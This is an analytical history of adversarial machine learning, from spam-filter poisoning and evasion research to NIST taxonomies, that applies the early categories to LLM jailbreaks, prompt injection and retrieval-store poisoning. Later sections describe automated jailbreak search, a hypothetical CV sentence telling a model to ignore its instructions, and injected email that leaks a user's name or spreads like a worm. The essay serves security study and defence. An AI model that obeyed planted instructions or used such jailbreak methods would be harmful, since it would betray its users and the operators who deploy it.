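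Their guarantee does not directly apply to a classifier that retrains on the data it receives. In the model, the defender sees exactly which steps the attacker took, and spending more to defend a step always makes that step more expensive for the attacker. After a poisoning attack, however, a designer may not know which training examples came from the attacker, and retraining on all of them can make the classifier worse. The designer may not even notice the attack. For example, if a competitor gets a firm's filter to block a bid, the firm may never find out.

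## Workshops, journal issues and seminars, 2007 to 2012

Between 2007 and 2012, several research groups came to treat their work as one subject, partly through a few workshops and a special issue of a journal. Among them were Kloft and Laskov, who developed their worst-case calculations in Germany; Biggio and colleagues, who ran their simulations in Sardinia; and the Berkeley group, which wrote its taxonomy in California.

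### The NIPS workshop and its questions

Researchers had met before to discuss machine learning and security, but their main interest was in using learning to catch intruders. In their introduction to a group of papers in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, Chan and Lippmann (2006) counted two edited books and two workshops, one in 2003 and one in 2004. They wrote that researchers were studying learning algorithms to detect attacks more efficiently and reliably.

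In December 2007, Richard Lippmann of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Pavel Laskov of the University of Tübingen and Fraunhofer FIRST, a research institute in Berlin, ran a workshop about attacks on machine learning algorithms. It was one of 15 to 20 workshops that NIPS, a leading machine learning conference, planned for 7 and 8 December in Whistler, Canada (NIPS, 2007).

The announcement for the NIPS workshop *Machine Learning in Adversarial Environments for Computer Security* described security as a difficult area because adversaries manipulate training data (causative attacks, in the terms of the taxonomy) and also vary their techniques to defeat new systems (exploratory attacks). The organisers wanted to find out whether different security applications shared problems, solutions and theory, and whether machine learning could work well against an adversary at all. The Berkeley group had asked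 the second question in the title of its 2006 paper. The contributions included *Learning To Predict Bad Behavior* (Ahmed Syed, Feamster and Gray, 2008).

Less than seven weeks later, on 23 January 2008, Laskov invited papers for a special issue of the journal *Machine Learning*, which he and Lippmann would edit (Laskov, 2008, *CfP*). He called the workshop an initial discussion and wrote that nobody yet understood well how learning systems behave in adversarial environments. Researchers had found attacks on particular applications and designed algorithms for particular cases, such as an attacker who deletes features. He thought the field also needed a more general theory and a better idea of what the applications had in common.

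He asked how an adversary can influence each stage of learning, how much effort it takes to evade or subvert a classifier, and how much accuracy a designer has to give up for robustness. Some answers already existed for simple cases. Barreno and colleagues had calculated how many points it takes to move the sphere detector, and Lowd and Meek had counted the queries needed to evade a linear filter. But designers of other kinds of classifiers could not use either result to work out how much effort an attack would take.

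### AISec, from position paper to invited talk

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) held its first workshop on security and artificial intelligence (AISec) on 27 October 2008 in Alexandria, Virginia, alongside one of the main conferences on computer security. The programme was broader than the one at Whistler. It included a paper on captchas, the puzzles that websites use to tell people from programs, and another on software that learns its users' privacy preferences, according to the computer science bibliography dblp (*1st AISecCCS 2008*, 2008).

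The Berkeley group contributed a position paper, *Open Problems in the Security of Learning*, in which Barreno, Bartlett and colleagues (2008) proposed three directions for research. The first was to find bounds on how much an adversary can influence a learner. The second was to determine how much each capability helps an attacker, whose success depends largely on his information and influence. The group later pursued this second direction in its tests on the network detector, with attackers who knew different amounts about the traffic. The third direction was to develop techniques for secure learning.

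The second AISec took place in Chicago on 9 November 2009. Its organisers wrote in the preface to ACM's *AISec '09* (2009) that they wanted to stimulate collaboration between the security and AI communities. Laskov and Kloft contributed a four-page paper on their framework for calculating the worst case. By then, the Berkeley and German groups were publishing on the same problem at AISec.

J. D. Tygar, a security researcher at Berkeley who had worked on the taxonomy from the start, gave an invited talk at AISec in 2010. Huang and colleagues expanded it into their 2011 paper, which added privacy to the taxonomy. They called the field "adversarial machine learning" and defined it as the study of effective learning techniques against an adversarial opponent. The group had earlier called it "secure learning", and both names remained in use.

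The group also presented its work to data mining researchers. Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2011) set out models and open problems in *Classifier Evasion*, a paper for a 2010 workshop on privacy and security. Christos Dimitrakakis and Aikaterini Mitrokotsa, who co-edited the workshop's proceedings, later joined the Berkeley researchers at a seminar in Germany.

AISec still meets every year. Its 18th edition included work on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a language model processes (AISec, 2025).

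### The special issue and its late article

Laskov and Lippmann planned to make final decisions on the special issue by 22 August 2008, but it did not appear until 2010. It contained four papers.

| Authors | Subject |
|---|---|
| Barreno, Nelson, Joseph and Tygar | The taxonomy, the learning game and the attacks on SpamBayes |
| Dekel, Shamir and Xiao | Classifiers that still work when features are missing or corrupted |
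| Song, Locasto and colleagues | Programs that rewrite malicious code so that detectors miss it |
| Abernethy, Chapelle and Castillo | Detecting web pages designed to manipulate search rankings |

Only the Berkeley article dealt at length with poisoned training data. The other three were mainly about inputs that an attacker alters or designs to get past a trained classifier, which the Berkeley group had already found in its survey to be the best-studied kind of attack. Two of the most direct answers to Laskov's question about effort appeared instead at a 2010 conference on artificial intelligence and statistics: Kloft and Laskov's analysis of the sphere detector and the Berkeley group's work on near-optimal evasion.

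In their introduction, the editors called the Berkeley scheme "a standard taxonomy" of the attacks to expect. This was a considerable endorsement, since Laskov had written two years earlier that the field lacked a general understanding, although the editors had chosen the article themselves. They argued that limits on how an adversary can manipulate the data make these problems tractable. This matches the results of the period, since Kloft and Laskov could guarantee little about the sphere detector until they limited the attacker's share of the traffic. The editors still considered the area relatively new. They listed several open problems, including predicting how arms races would develop, finding defences that last, and processing data on the scale of the internet.

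Barreno, Nelson and colleagues submitted *The security of machine learning*, the best-known article in the issue, on 8 April 2008, eight days after the deadline. The journal accepted it on 15 April 2010 and published it online on 20 May.

The delay left the 2010 survey two years out of date on poisoning. It cites nothing published after 2008, although the authors revised the text before publication. This probably explains why it omits their own gradual poisoning of the network detector, which they published in 2009. It also omits Kloft and Laskov's analysis of detectors that discard old data, which qualified the optimistic bound of 2006.

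### Dagstuhl, September 2012

Schloss Dagstuhl is a German centre where computer scientists meet for about a week at a time. Its Perspectives Workshops bring together about 25 senior researchers to discuss the direction of a field more than their own latest results. Dagstuhl says the participants produce a manifesto as well as a report. The workshop on machine learning and security ran from 9 to 14 September 2012, according to Dagstuhl's *Machine Learning Methods for Computer Security* (2012). Some later accounts date it to 2013, probably because the report and the manifesto came out that year.

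Anthony Joseph and Tygar of Berkeley organised it with Laskov, who was by then only at Tübingen, and Fabio Roli of Cagliari. Of the 29 listed participants, ten worked in Germany, nine in the United States and four in Cagliari. Lippmann came, as did Daniel Lowd, who had studied evasion with Meek. Most participants were academics, but others came from Google, Microsoft, the music service SoundCloud and the German federal office for information security.

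By this time researchers had begun to move between the groups. Blaine Nelson, who wrote his dissertation at Berkeley, had moved to Laskov's university by 2011 and coordinated the workshop. Earlier in 2012, Nelson, Laskov and Battista Biggio of Cagliari had published their attack on support vector machines. Benjamin Rubinstein had gone from Berkeley to Microsoft, and Konrad Rieck had gone from the Technical University of Berlin to Göttingen. Rachel Greenstadt, whose position paper appeared alongside the Berkeley group's at the first AISec, also attended.

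Joint papers followed the Dagstuhl workshop. *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (2013) has eight authors, six of whom had been at Dagstuhl, three from Cagliari and three from Tübingen. A course *Reading List* also includes an AISec 2013 paper on adversarial drift by Greenstadt, Joseph, Tygar and others. Collaboration had started before the workshop, so the workshop alone cannot account for these papers.

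The workshop featured 22 invited talks. Joseph, Laskov and colleagues (2013) reported in *Machine Learning Methods for Computer Security* that the talks covered subjects including data sanitisation, privacy-preserving learning, measures of security, digital forensics and attackers' use of machine learning. The participants then split into three working groups, on how security practitioners use machine learning, on secure learning and on future applications.

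Throughout the week, participants raised the concern that many people in security were uneasy about machine learning and reluctant to use it. They thought learning methods had to become more transparent and easier to interpret before practitioners would trust them. Many also asked how human operators could guide a learner, interpret its results and prevent unintended consequences.

The German press was more optimistic. The news site FAZ.net ran an article whose headline translates as "With every cyberattack, the computer gets smarter".

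Joseph and colleagues set out research priorities in the manifesto, which has the same title as the report. Some were traditional uses of learning in security, such as detecting attacks and analysing malicious software. Others concerned the methods of secure learning, especially formal approaches with provable guarantees. The manifesto also listed applications outside computer security where somebody may want a classifier to fail, including plagiarism detection, copyright enforcement and sentiment analysis, which estimates from a text whether its writer approves of something. For example, a company that posts fake reviews of its own products has an interest in misleading a sentiment classifier, much as a spammer does with a spam filter.

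### Problems that reappear

Barreno and colleagues promised a list of open problems in the abstract of their 2006 paper. Comparing the questions they raised with the research directions of 2008 and the priorities of 2012 gives some idea of how much the field had progressed.

On all three occasions, researchers considered limits on what an attacker can achieve. In 2006, the Berkeley group had a bound for one attack on one deliberately simple detector. In 2008, it proposed looking for general bounds on adversarial influence. In 2012, the manifesto still described research into learning methods with provable robustness as limited. Progress in between included Kloft and Laskov's guarantee for the sphere detector and the regret bound for combinations of classifiers, but neither result bounded the harm an attacker could do to classifiers in general.

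Researchers also returned to the question of what the attacker knows. The 2006 paper considered what the defender could usefully keep secret. In 2008, the group asked how much particular information helps the attacker. At Dagstuhl, researchers discussed how to represent the adversary within the learning problem and use game theory to design algorithms. Existing models included the games of Dalvi and colleagues and of the Berkeley group, which differ in the order of moves. Michael Brückner and Tobias Scheffer, who both came to Dagstuhl, had studied "static" games in 2009, in which neither side sees the other's choice before making its own. They looked for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither side can gain by changing its own alone.

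These models can recommend different filters for the same spammer, and the right one depends on what he can learn about the filter. A spammer with a copy of a public filter can respond to it exactly, so the defender should assume that he moves second. A spammer who gets no feedback has to guess what the filter will be.

Barreno and colleagues opened their 2010 article by asking how to evaluate a learning system and decide whether it meets the requirements for secure learning. The Dagstuhl participants returned to this question, asking for a proper definition of the security objective and for benchmarks, even though the Cagliari group had by then published its first papers on security evaluation. A benchmark needs a definition of success, because a filter that lets no spam through but blocks one important bid would pass an integrity test but might fail an availability test.

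Benchmarks also suit this field less well than most. Researchers can compare two handwriting-recognition programs on the same fixed collection of digits because the digits do not change in response. But a fixed collection of attacks tests a filter only against attackers who have never seen that filter. To measure security against an adaptive attacker, a benchmark would have to specify what the attacker knows and how he chooses his next attack, as in Biggio and colleagues' simulations.

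The emphasis at Dagstuhl on trust and human operators was not among the three directions of 2008, and it may conflict with older advice. If a filter shows an administrator which words led it to block a message, he can spot a mistake more easily, but a spammer who obtains the same explanation no longer has to find those words by probing. A designer can show explanations only to trusted staff, but that raises the 2006 question again of how much secrecy a defender can count on. Human oversight also has limits, since correct labels did not protect the filter in the "invoice" example.

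The same people kept returning to these questions. The last part of a 2019 book by Joseph, Nelson, Rubinstein and Tygar covers future directions and includes their chapter *Adversarial Machine Learning Challenges*. Biggio, Laskov and Rieck organised another seminar, Dagstuhl's *Security of Machine Learning* (2022), with Nicholas Carlini of Google. In their report on a later seminar about language models, Günnemann, Laskov and colleagues asked which defences are effective and whether an adversary can violate users' privacy by interacting with a model. Huang and colleagues had asked much the same questions about classifiers in 2011.

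## How the vocabulary changed from 2013 to today's standards

From about 2014, many researchers studying attacks on learning systems turned from spam filters and intrusion detectors to deep neural networks, which pass data through many layers of simple computing units. They replaced some of the early terms and gave others new meanings. Government bodies later drew on both the early and the newer terms.

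### The argument over when the field began

The vocabulary began to change when Szegedy and colleagues found that altering a picture too slightly for a person to notice can make a deep network misidentify the object in it. They called such altered inputs adversarial examples, and many later papers treated 2014 as the year the field began.

Biggio and Roli called that date a misconception in *Wild Patterns* (2018). They considered the altered spam of Dalvi and colleagues and of Lowd and Meek to be the first adversarial examples against linear classifiers, and also cited the 2006 taxonomy and the workshops at NIPS, AISec and Dagstuhl as evidence. They argued that newcomers had rediscovered old methods, including the surrogate classifier, which an attacker trains on similar data and uses to develop an attack before trying it on the real target. Biggio and Roli's group had described this method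 in 2013, before other researchers used it to defeat a defence for deep networks.

Their argument about the date is convincing, although they were defending the priority of their own work. But the earlier research did not make the new finding redundant. Before 2013, researchers knew how to evade linear classifiers, and many thought nonlinear ones might be safer. Šrndić and Laskov reported in 2013 that their most aggressive attack on a nonlinear detector of harmful PDF files worked for only 0.025% of files. Biggio and Roli's group then evaded nonlinear classifiers, including neural networks, by following the gradient of the classifier's output, and Šrndić and Laskov used this method to defeat PDF detectors they had thought robust. Szegedy and colleagues independently found a similar method while trying to understand what deep networks learn.

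In 1988, Kearns and Li studied an adversary who corrupts training data, which maktheir work an early study of poisoning. Biggio and Roli traced the field's first seminal work to 2004, which is too late if the field includes such attacks. The latest edition of *Adversarial Machine Learning: A Taxonomy and Terminology of Attacks and Mitigations* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), voluntary guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), mistakenly traces evasion to Kearns and Li's work and dates poisoning only to 2006.

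### Poisoning and evasion

By 2018, according to Biggio and Roli, most people called causative attacks "poisoning" and exploratory attacks "evasion". Both words were already in use when the Berkeley group proposed its taxonomy. Wagner and Soto had written about evasion attacks in 2002, and Graham-Cumming had written about Bayesian poisoning in 2006.

Neither new word exactly matches the one it replaced. "Evasion" is narrower than "exploratory", because someone who probes a hospital's spam filter for medical information is not trying to get a message past it. Biggio and Roli treat the two words as equivalent in their definitions, but their table of attacks has a separate entry for extracting a model or reconstructing private data, which, like evasion, do not interfere with training.

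*A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning*, a 2019 NIST draft by Tabassi, Burns and colleagues, kept "exploratory" as the broader term and divided exploratory attacks into evasion and "oracle attacks", in which the attacker learns something from the model's outputs. An oracle attack may reveal the model's parameters (extraction), reconstruct training data (inversion) or show whether a particular record was in the training set (membership inference).

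Researchers still disagree about what "exploratory" means. One paper from 2025 uses it for all attacks on deployed models, which would include evasion, and another uses it only for attacks that extract information, which would not.

"Poisoning" has become broader than "causative". The 2006 definition of "causative" concerned influence over training data. Tabassi and colleagues also counted tampering with the learning algorithm as poisoning. NIST's later editions include model poisoning, in which the attacker changes the model's parameters. This can happen in federated learning, where many devices train a shared model and send their updates to a server. An attacker who controls one device can send a harmful update without adding anything to the training data.

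Researchers have also introduced the term "clean-label" poisoning for attacks in which the attacker supplies training examples but cannot choose their labels. The earlier dictionary attack on SpamBayes fits this description, since the attacker's messages always entered the training set as spam.

Many people took the newer term "adversarial example" to mean that the attacker must change the input as little as possible. Biggio and Roli called this another misconception, which arose because Szegedy and colleagues were studying how sensitive networks are to small changes, not how secure they are. A spammer, for example, can rewrite most of a message as long as it still sells the product.

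NIST's definition has moved towards this view. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2024) defined adversarial examples as inputs whose label an attacker can change "with only minimal perturbation". In the 2025 edition, they put "often" before that phrase and added cases from outside the laboratory. In the second half of 2020, for instance, the identity-checking service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks, some by people wearing masks.

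The terms for an attacker's knowledge changed too. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, a black-box attacker knows little or nothing beyond the answers to his queries, and a gray-box attacker is in between. Some authors describe black-box attacks as needing no knowledge, but Biggio and Roli objected that the attacker must know something about the features. For example, adding code that never runs will not affect a detector that watches what a program does when it runs.

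### Two meanings of "targeted"

In the 2006 taxonomy, a targeted attack was one aimed at particular inputs. In research on deep networks, "targeted" often means that the attacker wants a particular wrong answer. The early researchers had little need for this second meaning because their classifiers gave only two answers, so a filter that mislabeled a spam message could only label it as legitimate.

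Biggio and Roli worked with a robot's vision system that distinguished 28 kinds of objects, including cups, detergents and hair sprays. Because the system had so many possible answers, they used separate terms for two choices an attacker makes. Attack specificity describes which inputs he wants the classifier to get wrong, and error specificity describes which wrong answer he wants. An error is "specific" if he wants a particular wrong answer and "generic" if any will do.

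Suppose an attacker wants the robot to misidentify one particular bottle of detergent and does not care what it identifies the bottle as. This attack is targeted in the 2006 sense but not in the newer one. If he instead wants the robot to identify an object as a cup, no matter which object he shows it, the attack is targeted only in the newer sense.

The second choice, between a generic error and a specific one, also affects how hard the attack is. Suppose the classifier gives a picture of the bottle a score of 0.6 for detergent, 0.3 for hair spray and 0.1 for cup. The attacker only has to close the gap of 0.3 between detergent and hair spray to cause a generic error, but has to close a gap of 0.5 to get the answer "cup".

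Biggio and Roli explained in a footnote that they avoided calling error-specific attacks "targeted" because this could cause confusion. Yet a figure they took from an earlier paper still has the labels "targeted" and "indiscriminate" for the two kinds of error.

The confusion spread to official definitions. Tabassi and colleagues defined an indiscriminate attack in the old way, as one that aims to get any input misclassified, but defined "targeted misclassification" in the newer way, as forcing a particular answer. An attack that makes a classifier label every road sign as a speed limit sign is therefore both indiscriminate and targeted. They used a third term, "source-target misclassification", for an attack that forces a particular answer for a particular input.

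The 2025 edition also uses "targeted" in both senses. In evasion, an attack is targeted if the attacker chooses which wrong answer the model gives, while in poisoning, it is targeted if it changes the model's answers for a small number of chosen inputs.

### Integrity and availability outside the spam filter

The names of the security violations changed less than their definitions. The Berkeley group associated integrity violations with false negatives and, in its later papers, availability violations mainly with false positives. These definitions require one harmful class and one benign class. If a car's vision system reads a stop sign as a speed limit sign, for example, the error is neither a false positive nor a false negative.

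NIST's newer definition of an integrity violation avoids this problem. It covers any interference that makes a system "misperform against its intended objectives" and give the answers the attacker wants. But it moves some old attacks into a different category. The Berkeley group classified the focused attack on SpamBayes, which blocks one chosen legitimate message, as a targeted availability attack, while NIST treats targeted poisoning as an integrity violation.

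Availability poisoning has come to mean damage to a model's performance in general. The 2023 edition, which NIST published in January 2024, defined every availability attack as "indiscriminate". The 2025 edition replaced this with a definition based on whether other people can get timely and reliable access to the system. But that edition's section on poisoning still contrasts availability attacks, which typically make a model worse on all inputs, with targeted ones. The number of affected inputs therefore helps determine the type of violation, whereas Barreno and colleagues treated specificity and violation as independent axes.

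NIST does not apply even this distinction consistently. Its examples of availability poisoning include an attack that trains an industrial plant's detector to miss real attacks, which the Berkeley group would have called an integrity attack. They also include poisoning of centroid-based anomaly detectors such as the sphere detector, which Barreno and colleagues used to analyse a targeted integrity attack.

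One of the new categories fills a gap in the early scheme. Biggio and Roli arranged attacks in a table by the attacker's goal and by whether the attacker controls training data or only test data, and they left two cells empty. One was for attacks on availability through test data, a class for which Barreno and colleagues had struggled to find examples. NIST now lists energy-latency attacks in this class, because an attacker can disrupt a service with them just by sending queries. They resemble a hypothetical attack described by Barreno and colleagues, in which a spammer sends so many pictures that the filter falls behind.

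The other empty cell was for attacks on privacy by manipulating training data, which Huang and colleagues had considered in 2011. NIST doesn't list these separately among attacks on predictive systems, but its 2025 edition cites two studies in which poisoning helped an attacker infer general facts about a training set, such as the share of records with a sensitive attribute. For generative systems, that edition's index lists backdoor poisoning and "training data attacks" under privacy.

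### NIST's categories and the three axes

NIST released its first draft for comment in October 2019. It withdrew that draft in March 2023 and replaced it with a new one, which became the 2023 edition. The following table compares the categories in each version with the early axes.

| Early axis | 2019 draft | 2023 edition | 2025 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Influence:** causative or exploratory | Training attacks (data access, poisoning); testing attacks (evasion, oracle) | Training stage (poisoning); deployment stage (evasion, privacy) | The same stages, with availability attacks added at deployment |
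| **Violation:** integrity, availability or privacy | Integrity, availability, confidentiality (including privacy) | Integrity, availability, privacy; also abuse for generative systems | Integrity, availability, privacy; also misuse for generative systems |
| **Specificity:** targeted to indiscriminate | No separate dimension; "targeted" describes the wrong answer | No separate dimension; "targeted" is a type of poisoning | No separate dimension; "targeted" has both meanings |
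| **Outside the axes** | Attacker's knowledge, part of the system attacked, defences | System type, attacker's capabilities and knowledge | System type, attacker's capabilities and knowledge |

The stages differ slightly from the influence axis. Tabassi and colleagues classed stealing training data as a training attack, but under the 2010 definitions it would not be causative if the thief only copied the data, because copying has no influence on what the model learns.

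They also treated violations as consequences rather than as the attacker's goals, because an attack's result depends on the defences and may not be what the attacker intended. The Berkeley group had similarly grouped attacks by the failure they cause. NIST's later editions classify violations by the attacker's objectives, as Biggio and Roli had done.

"Privacy" also changed from the narrower term to the broader one. In the 2019 draft, it was a special case of confidentiality that concerned personal information. In the 2025 edition, NIST explains that researchers who study attacks on machine learning tend to use "privacy" to cover confidentiality as well, so stealing a company's model counts as a privacy compromise even if it reveals nothing about any person.

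For predictive systems, which include classifiers, NIST kept the three violations and the distinction between attacks during training and attacks after it. It added a list of six capabilities an attacker may have: controlling training data, choosing labels, controlling test inputs, controlling the model, controlling its source code, and sending queries. NIST dropped specificity as a separate dimension. The 2019 draft still gave "causative" and "exploratory" as other names for poisoning and for testing attacks, but neither term is among the main categories of the later editions.

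The acronym RONI, which names a defence, stayed in use, but its expansion changed. The 2019 draft correctly expands it as "Reject on Negative Impact", but the 2025 edition expands it as "Region of Non-Interest".

For generative systems, which produce text, images or other content, NIST again kept the three violations but added a fourth goal. The 2023 edition called it "abuse". The 2025 edition has "misuse", which means getting around the owner's restrictions on the system's use. NIST also added "resource control", the ability to change documents or web pages that a model will read while it works. The introduction to the 2023 edition still listed evasion among the attacks on generative systems. The corresponding list in 2025 has poisoning, direct prompting and indirect prompt injection, but not evasion.

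The 2025 edition also has an index with an identifier for each type of attack. In a presentation on the new edition, its lead author, Vassilev, said the index would let people refer to attacks more precisely and help companies build products that check compliance. The index groups attacks by what the attacker wants to achieve, except for supply chain attacks, which have a separate heading because they are defined by how they reach a system, through models or components from outside suppliers.

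The March 2025 edition appears to be the latest. The OECD.AI Policy Navigator, an international database of AI policies, still listed it in May 2026. In June 2025, NIST said on the report's web page that the first page of the index contained an error, which it would correct in a future revision.

The index lists some attacks in several places. Prompt injection, for instance, has a single identifier but appears under availability, integrity, privacy and misuse, because an attacker can use it for any of these purposes.

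## Jailbreaks and prompt injection under the early categories

Unlike a spam filter, which chooses between a few labels, a large language model answers in free text. Developers first train the model to predict text from a vast collection, much of it from the web, and it acquires many abilities this way, including some that could help a person do harm. In a later stage called safety training, developers use answers that people have written or rated to train the model further, partly so that it refuses certain requests. Users can sometimes get around the refusals, and outsiders can sometimes plant instructions in material that the model reads. Neither attack requires access to the training data, so both would be exploratory under the early taxonomy.

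### Jailbreaks as exploratory integrity attacks

A jailbreak is an input with which a user gets a language model to do what its developers trained it to refuse. The user changes only the prompt, which is the text sent to the model, and not the weights, which are the numbers the model learned in training. Harmful content then gets past a barrier that should have stopped it, much as a disguised advertisement gets past a spam filter. The specificity axis runs from targeted jailbreaks, in which the user wants one particular forbidden answer, to indiscriminate ones, in which any forbidden answer will do.

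Jailbreak methods also resemble evasion methods. Vassilev and colleagues attribute some jailbreaks to "mismatched generalization", in which a request takes a form that safety training did not cover but that the model can still process because its earlier training was much broader. "V1@gra" got past filters for a similar reason, since the spelling was missing from the training set but customers could read it. Other jailbreaks exploit the conflict between the model's training to follow instructions and its training to refuse. A spam filter has no such conflict because it takes no instructions from the people who send mail.

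Attackers can automate the search for jailbreak prompts. Some use the gradients of a model with public weights to find a prompt, then try it on a closed model, much as earlier attackers used surrogate classifiers. Others need only the target's replies. They use one language model to generate prompts and another to evaluate the replies, and the first uses the evaluations to improve its prompts. Graham-Cumming used feedback similarly when he trained a second spam filter on the first one's decisions.

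Vassilev and colleagues call an attack universal if it works for many separate requests. The specificity axis does not capture this breadth well. In the 2006 table, an indiscriminate integrity attacker succeeded if at least one intrusion got through, but a user with a universal jailbreak may get answers to most forbidden requests.

### Labels, assets and users

The early scheme rests on assumptions that do not hold for chatbots. Barreno and colleagues limited their 2010 analysis to classifiers with two labels and assumed that the defender could find out the true label of each input. A chatbot may refuse, answer fully, answer vaguely, or give a confident answer that is wrong and therefore useless. Some automated searches look for replies that begin by agreeing to the request, so they would count the useless answer as a success. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography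 to AI* (2026) therefore recommends judging jailbreaks on several dimensions.

People also disagree about which requests a model should refuse. A question about a lethal dose may come from a nurse or a poisoner, and it may not be possible to tell which from the text alone. The number of false negatives therefore depends on whose policy the evaluator applies. The "unsure" label in SpamBayes had raised a similar counting problem.

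A second difficulty is that the barrier and the asset it protects can be the same thing. Barreno and colleagues defined the integrity goal as keeping attackers from reaching an asset, such as the inbox behind a filter. In a simple chatbot, the model that should refuse a harmful request is also the one that can answer it. More safety training therefore changes the model that honest users rely on, whereas making a spam filter stricter does not alter the mail.

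On the other hand, a developer can try to remove the asset, which a mail provider cannot do. The developer can leave dangerous material out of the training data or try to make a trained model "unlearn" it. Vassilev and colleagues caution that leaving out such material may make the model worse at generalising and at recognising harmful content, and that attackers have extracted knowledge a model had supposedly unlearned.

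It is also less clear whom the barrier protects. *Beware EviLLM* (2026) notes that a jailbreak often has no obvious victim. If the answer helps someone commit a crime, the victims may never have used the chatbot.

In a jailbreak, the attacker is the person the system serves. A spam filter protects its user from outsiders, and the user is harmed if it fails. A chatbot has to serve many people, any of whom may be attacking it. The closest case in the early work was webmail, where Huang and colleagues expected some users to mislabel mail on purpose.

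Barreno and colleagues had mentioned denying the attacker feedback through measures such as not returning bounced mail. This is harder with a chatbot, which has to send its replies to the user. Operators can still limit the number of queries, withhold technical details such as the probability of each word, or ban users who appear malicious. Vassilev and colleagues note that such restrictions can interfere with legitimate use.

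The asset and the barrier are separate again when the model is part of an agent, a program that lets the model take actions such as sending e-mail or running code. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) points out that a jailbreak which would only produce forbidden text in a chatbot can become a command to read, write or send something in an agent. The model is then a barrier to files and accounts, some of which the user may have no right to access.

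### Classifiers that screen prompts and answers

Some developers add a separate classifier that checks prompts before they reach the model, or answers before they reach the user. The early categories fit these classifiers exactly. Such a classifier can have two labels, which its designer defines by labelling a training set, and its errors are ordinary false negatives and false positives.

An attacker commits evasion in the ordinary sense by disguising a harmful prompt so that the screen misses it but the model can still process it. The *Lifecycle* survey concludes that filters relying on words alone are fragile, because attackers can change the form of a text and keep its meaning.

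Causative attacks are also possible, at least in principle. If an operator retrains the screen on answers that users report as harmful, a group of users could report harmless answers on a topic they dislike. The screen might then learn to block that topic, which would be a causative availability attack like the "rogue filter" of 2010.

Vassilev and colleagues warn that a screen may tend to fail on the same prompts as the model, which would reduce the protection it gives. Suppose a model answers 10% of harmful requests and a screen misses 5% of them. If the failures are independent, 0.5% of harmful requests get past both. If every prompt that gets past the screen also works on the model, 5% of harmful requests get past both.

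Recent authors disagree about where evasion belongs. *Securing Educational LLMs* (2025) lists evasion and jailbreaks as separate classes of attack. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (2026), an audit of the literature on attacks against language models, divides jailbreaking into 316 narrow categories and puts 79 of them under "obfuscation & evasion". Under the 2010 definition, evasion and jailbreaks are both exploratory because neither affects training.

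### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

In a jailbreak, the attacker writes the prompt. In prompt injection, the attacker places instructions in a web page, e-mail or document that a model will process for somebody else. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) observes that people often confuse the two, although the attackers have different objectives. Vassilev and colleagues call injection through such material "indirect", because they also use "direct prompt injection" for a user who overrides the developer's instructions. They point out that the victim of an indirect injection is often the model's user.

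In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C (2025) describes a hypothetical recruiter who uses a language model to score CVs against a job's requirements. One candidate has hidden a sentence in his CV that tells the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve him for interview. If the model follows this instruction, the candidate has influenced the output of a system he has no access to.

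In one proof of concept that Vassilev and colleagues describe, injected text made a model persuade its user to reveal his name and then pass it to the attacker. An injected e-mail might also instruct an e-mail assistant to send similar messages to everyone in the user's address book, spreading like a worm.

Under the 2006 distinction between an attack and an intrusion, getting the model to follow the planted text is an attack on the learning system, while forwarding the user's private mail is an intrusion into the computer system around it. A jailbreak of a chatbot without tools involves only an attack.

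The candidate's sentence would be harmless if the recruiter had written it, since recruiters are entitled to approve people for interview. Whether the model should obey the sentence depends on its writer's authority, which the wording alone cannot show. In the notation of the early papers, the features x would have to include the source of each passage, and the model would have to take that source into account reliably.

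David C explains why it does not. In SQL injection, an older attack on websites, somebody types database commands into a field meant for data, such as a name. Programmers can prevent this by sending commands and data to the database separately, so that the database never runs the data as a command. A language model receives the developer's instructions and the CV as a single sequence of text and predicts what comes next from all of it. Developers can mark which part is data and train the model to give instructions priority, but David C regards these measures as adding a distinction that the underlying technology does not make. He thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever prevent prompt injection as completely as SQL injection.

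David C therefore prefers to treat the model as a confused deputy, a program with special privileges that an attacker with fewer privileges can induce to act for him. The recruiter's system may be able to open every application and send e-mail from the firm's account, and a candidate without those privileges may get it to do both. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls a language model "inherently confusable" and advises designers to limit the damage it can do.

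One rule he recommends, from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that a model should have only a party's privileges while it processes that party's text. A model reading a stranger's CV then couldn't open other applications or send mail for the firm. Ordinary software would enforce this limit, so it would hold however persuasive the planted text was.

The rule would not stop the hidden sentence from raising the candidate's own score, because the task is to score the CV and the candidate's text is supposed to influence the result. Limiting privileges protects the rest of the system but not the model's answer. David C accepts that some risk will remain, and suggests that a language model may be a poor choice for a system that cannot tolerate it.

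### The case for calling it evasion

There are still good reasons to classify prompt injection as evasion. It happens after training and does not change the model's weights. One can also describe the model as implicitly sorting each passage into instructions to follow and data to use. On this description, the model has mistaken the candidate's sentence, which is data, for an instruction, and the error corresponds to a false negative.

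The attacker's methods support this view. Vassilev and colleagues describe a program that searches for text that makes a model carry out injected instructions, even after other software has split up and filtered the document. This search is much like the early searches for an input that a classifier would accept. Some developers also run classifiers to detect injected instructions, and an attacker who gets past one has evaded it in the strict sense. David C warns against simply blocking known phrases, since an attacker can always reword them.

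The Berkeley group's 2006 proposal to watch for signs of probing also applies here. David C expects attackers to need several attempts and recommends watching for failed requests to an agent's tools.

The evasion account describes how the planted text gets treated as an instruction, and it suggests testing the system against an attacker who adapts to its defences. The confused-deputy account explains why this mistake is harmful and which permissions a designer should remove. It matters most for agents, because the same planted sentence can do little harm through a model that only writes summaries but a great deal through one that can move money. The early taxonomy has no axis for the privileges of the system around the classifier.

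### Poisoned memory and retrieval stores

Many systems search a collection of documents for passages relevant to a question and add them to the prompt, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Some agents also keep a memory, such as notes from earlier conversations. Anyone who can add to these stores can change how the system answers later questions without changing the model's weights. Vassilev and colleagues cite work in which a single planted document served several aims.

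Whether this is a causative attack depends on what counts as the classifier. Let q be a user's question, S the contents of the store, and g the model with its fixed weights. Leaving aside any randomness, the answer is

g(q, S).

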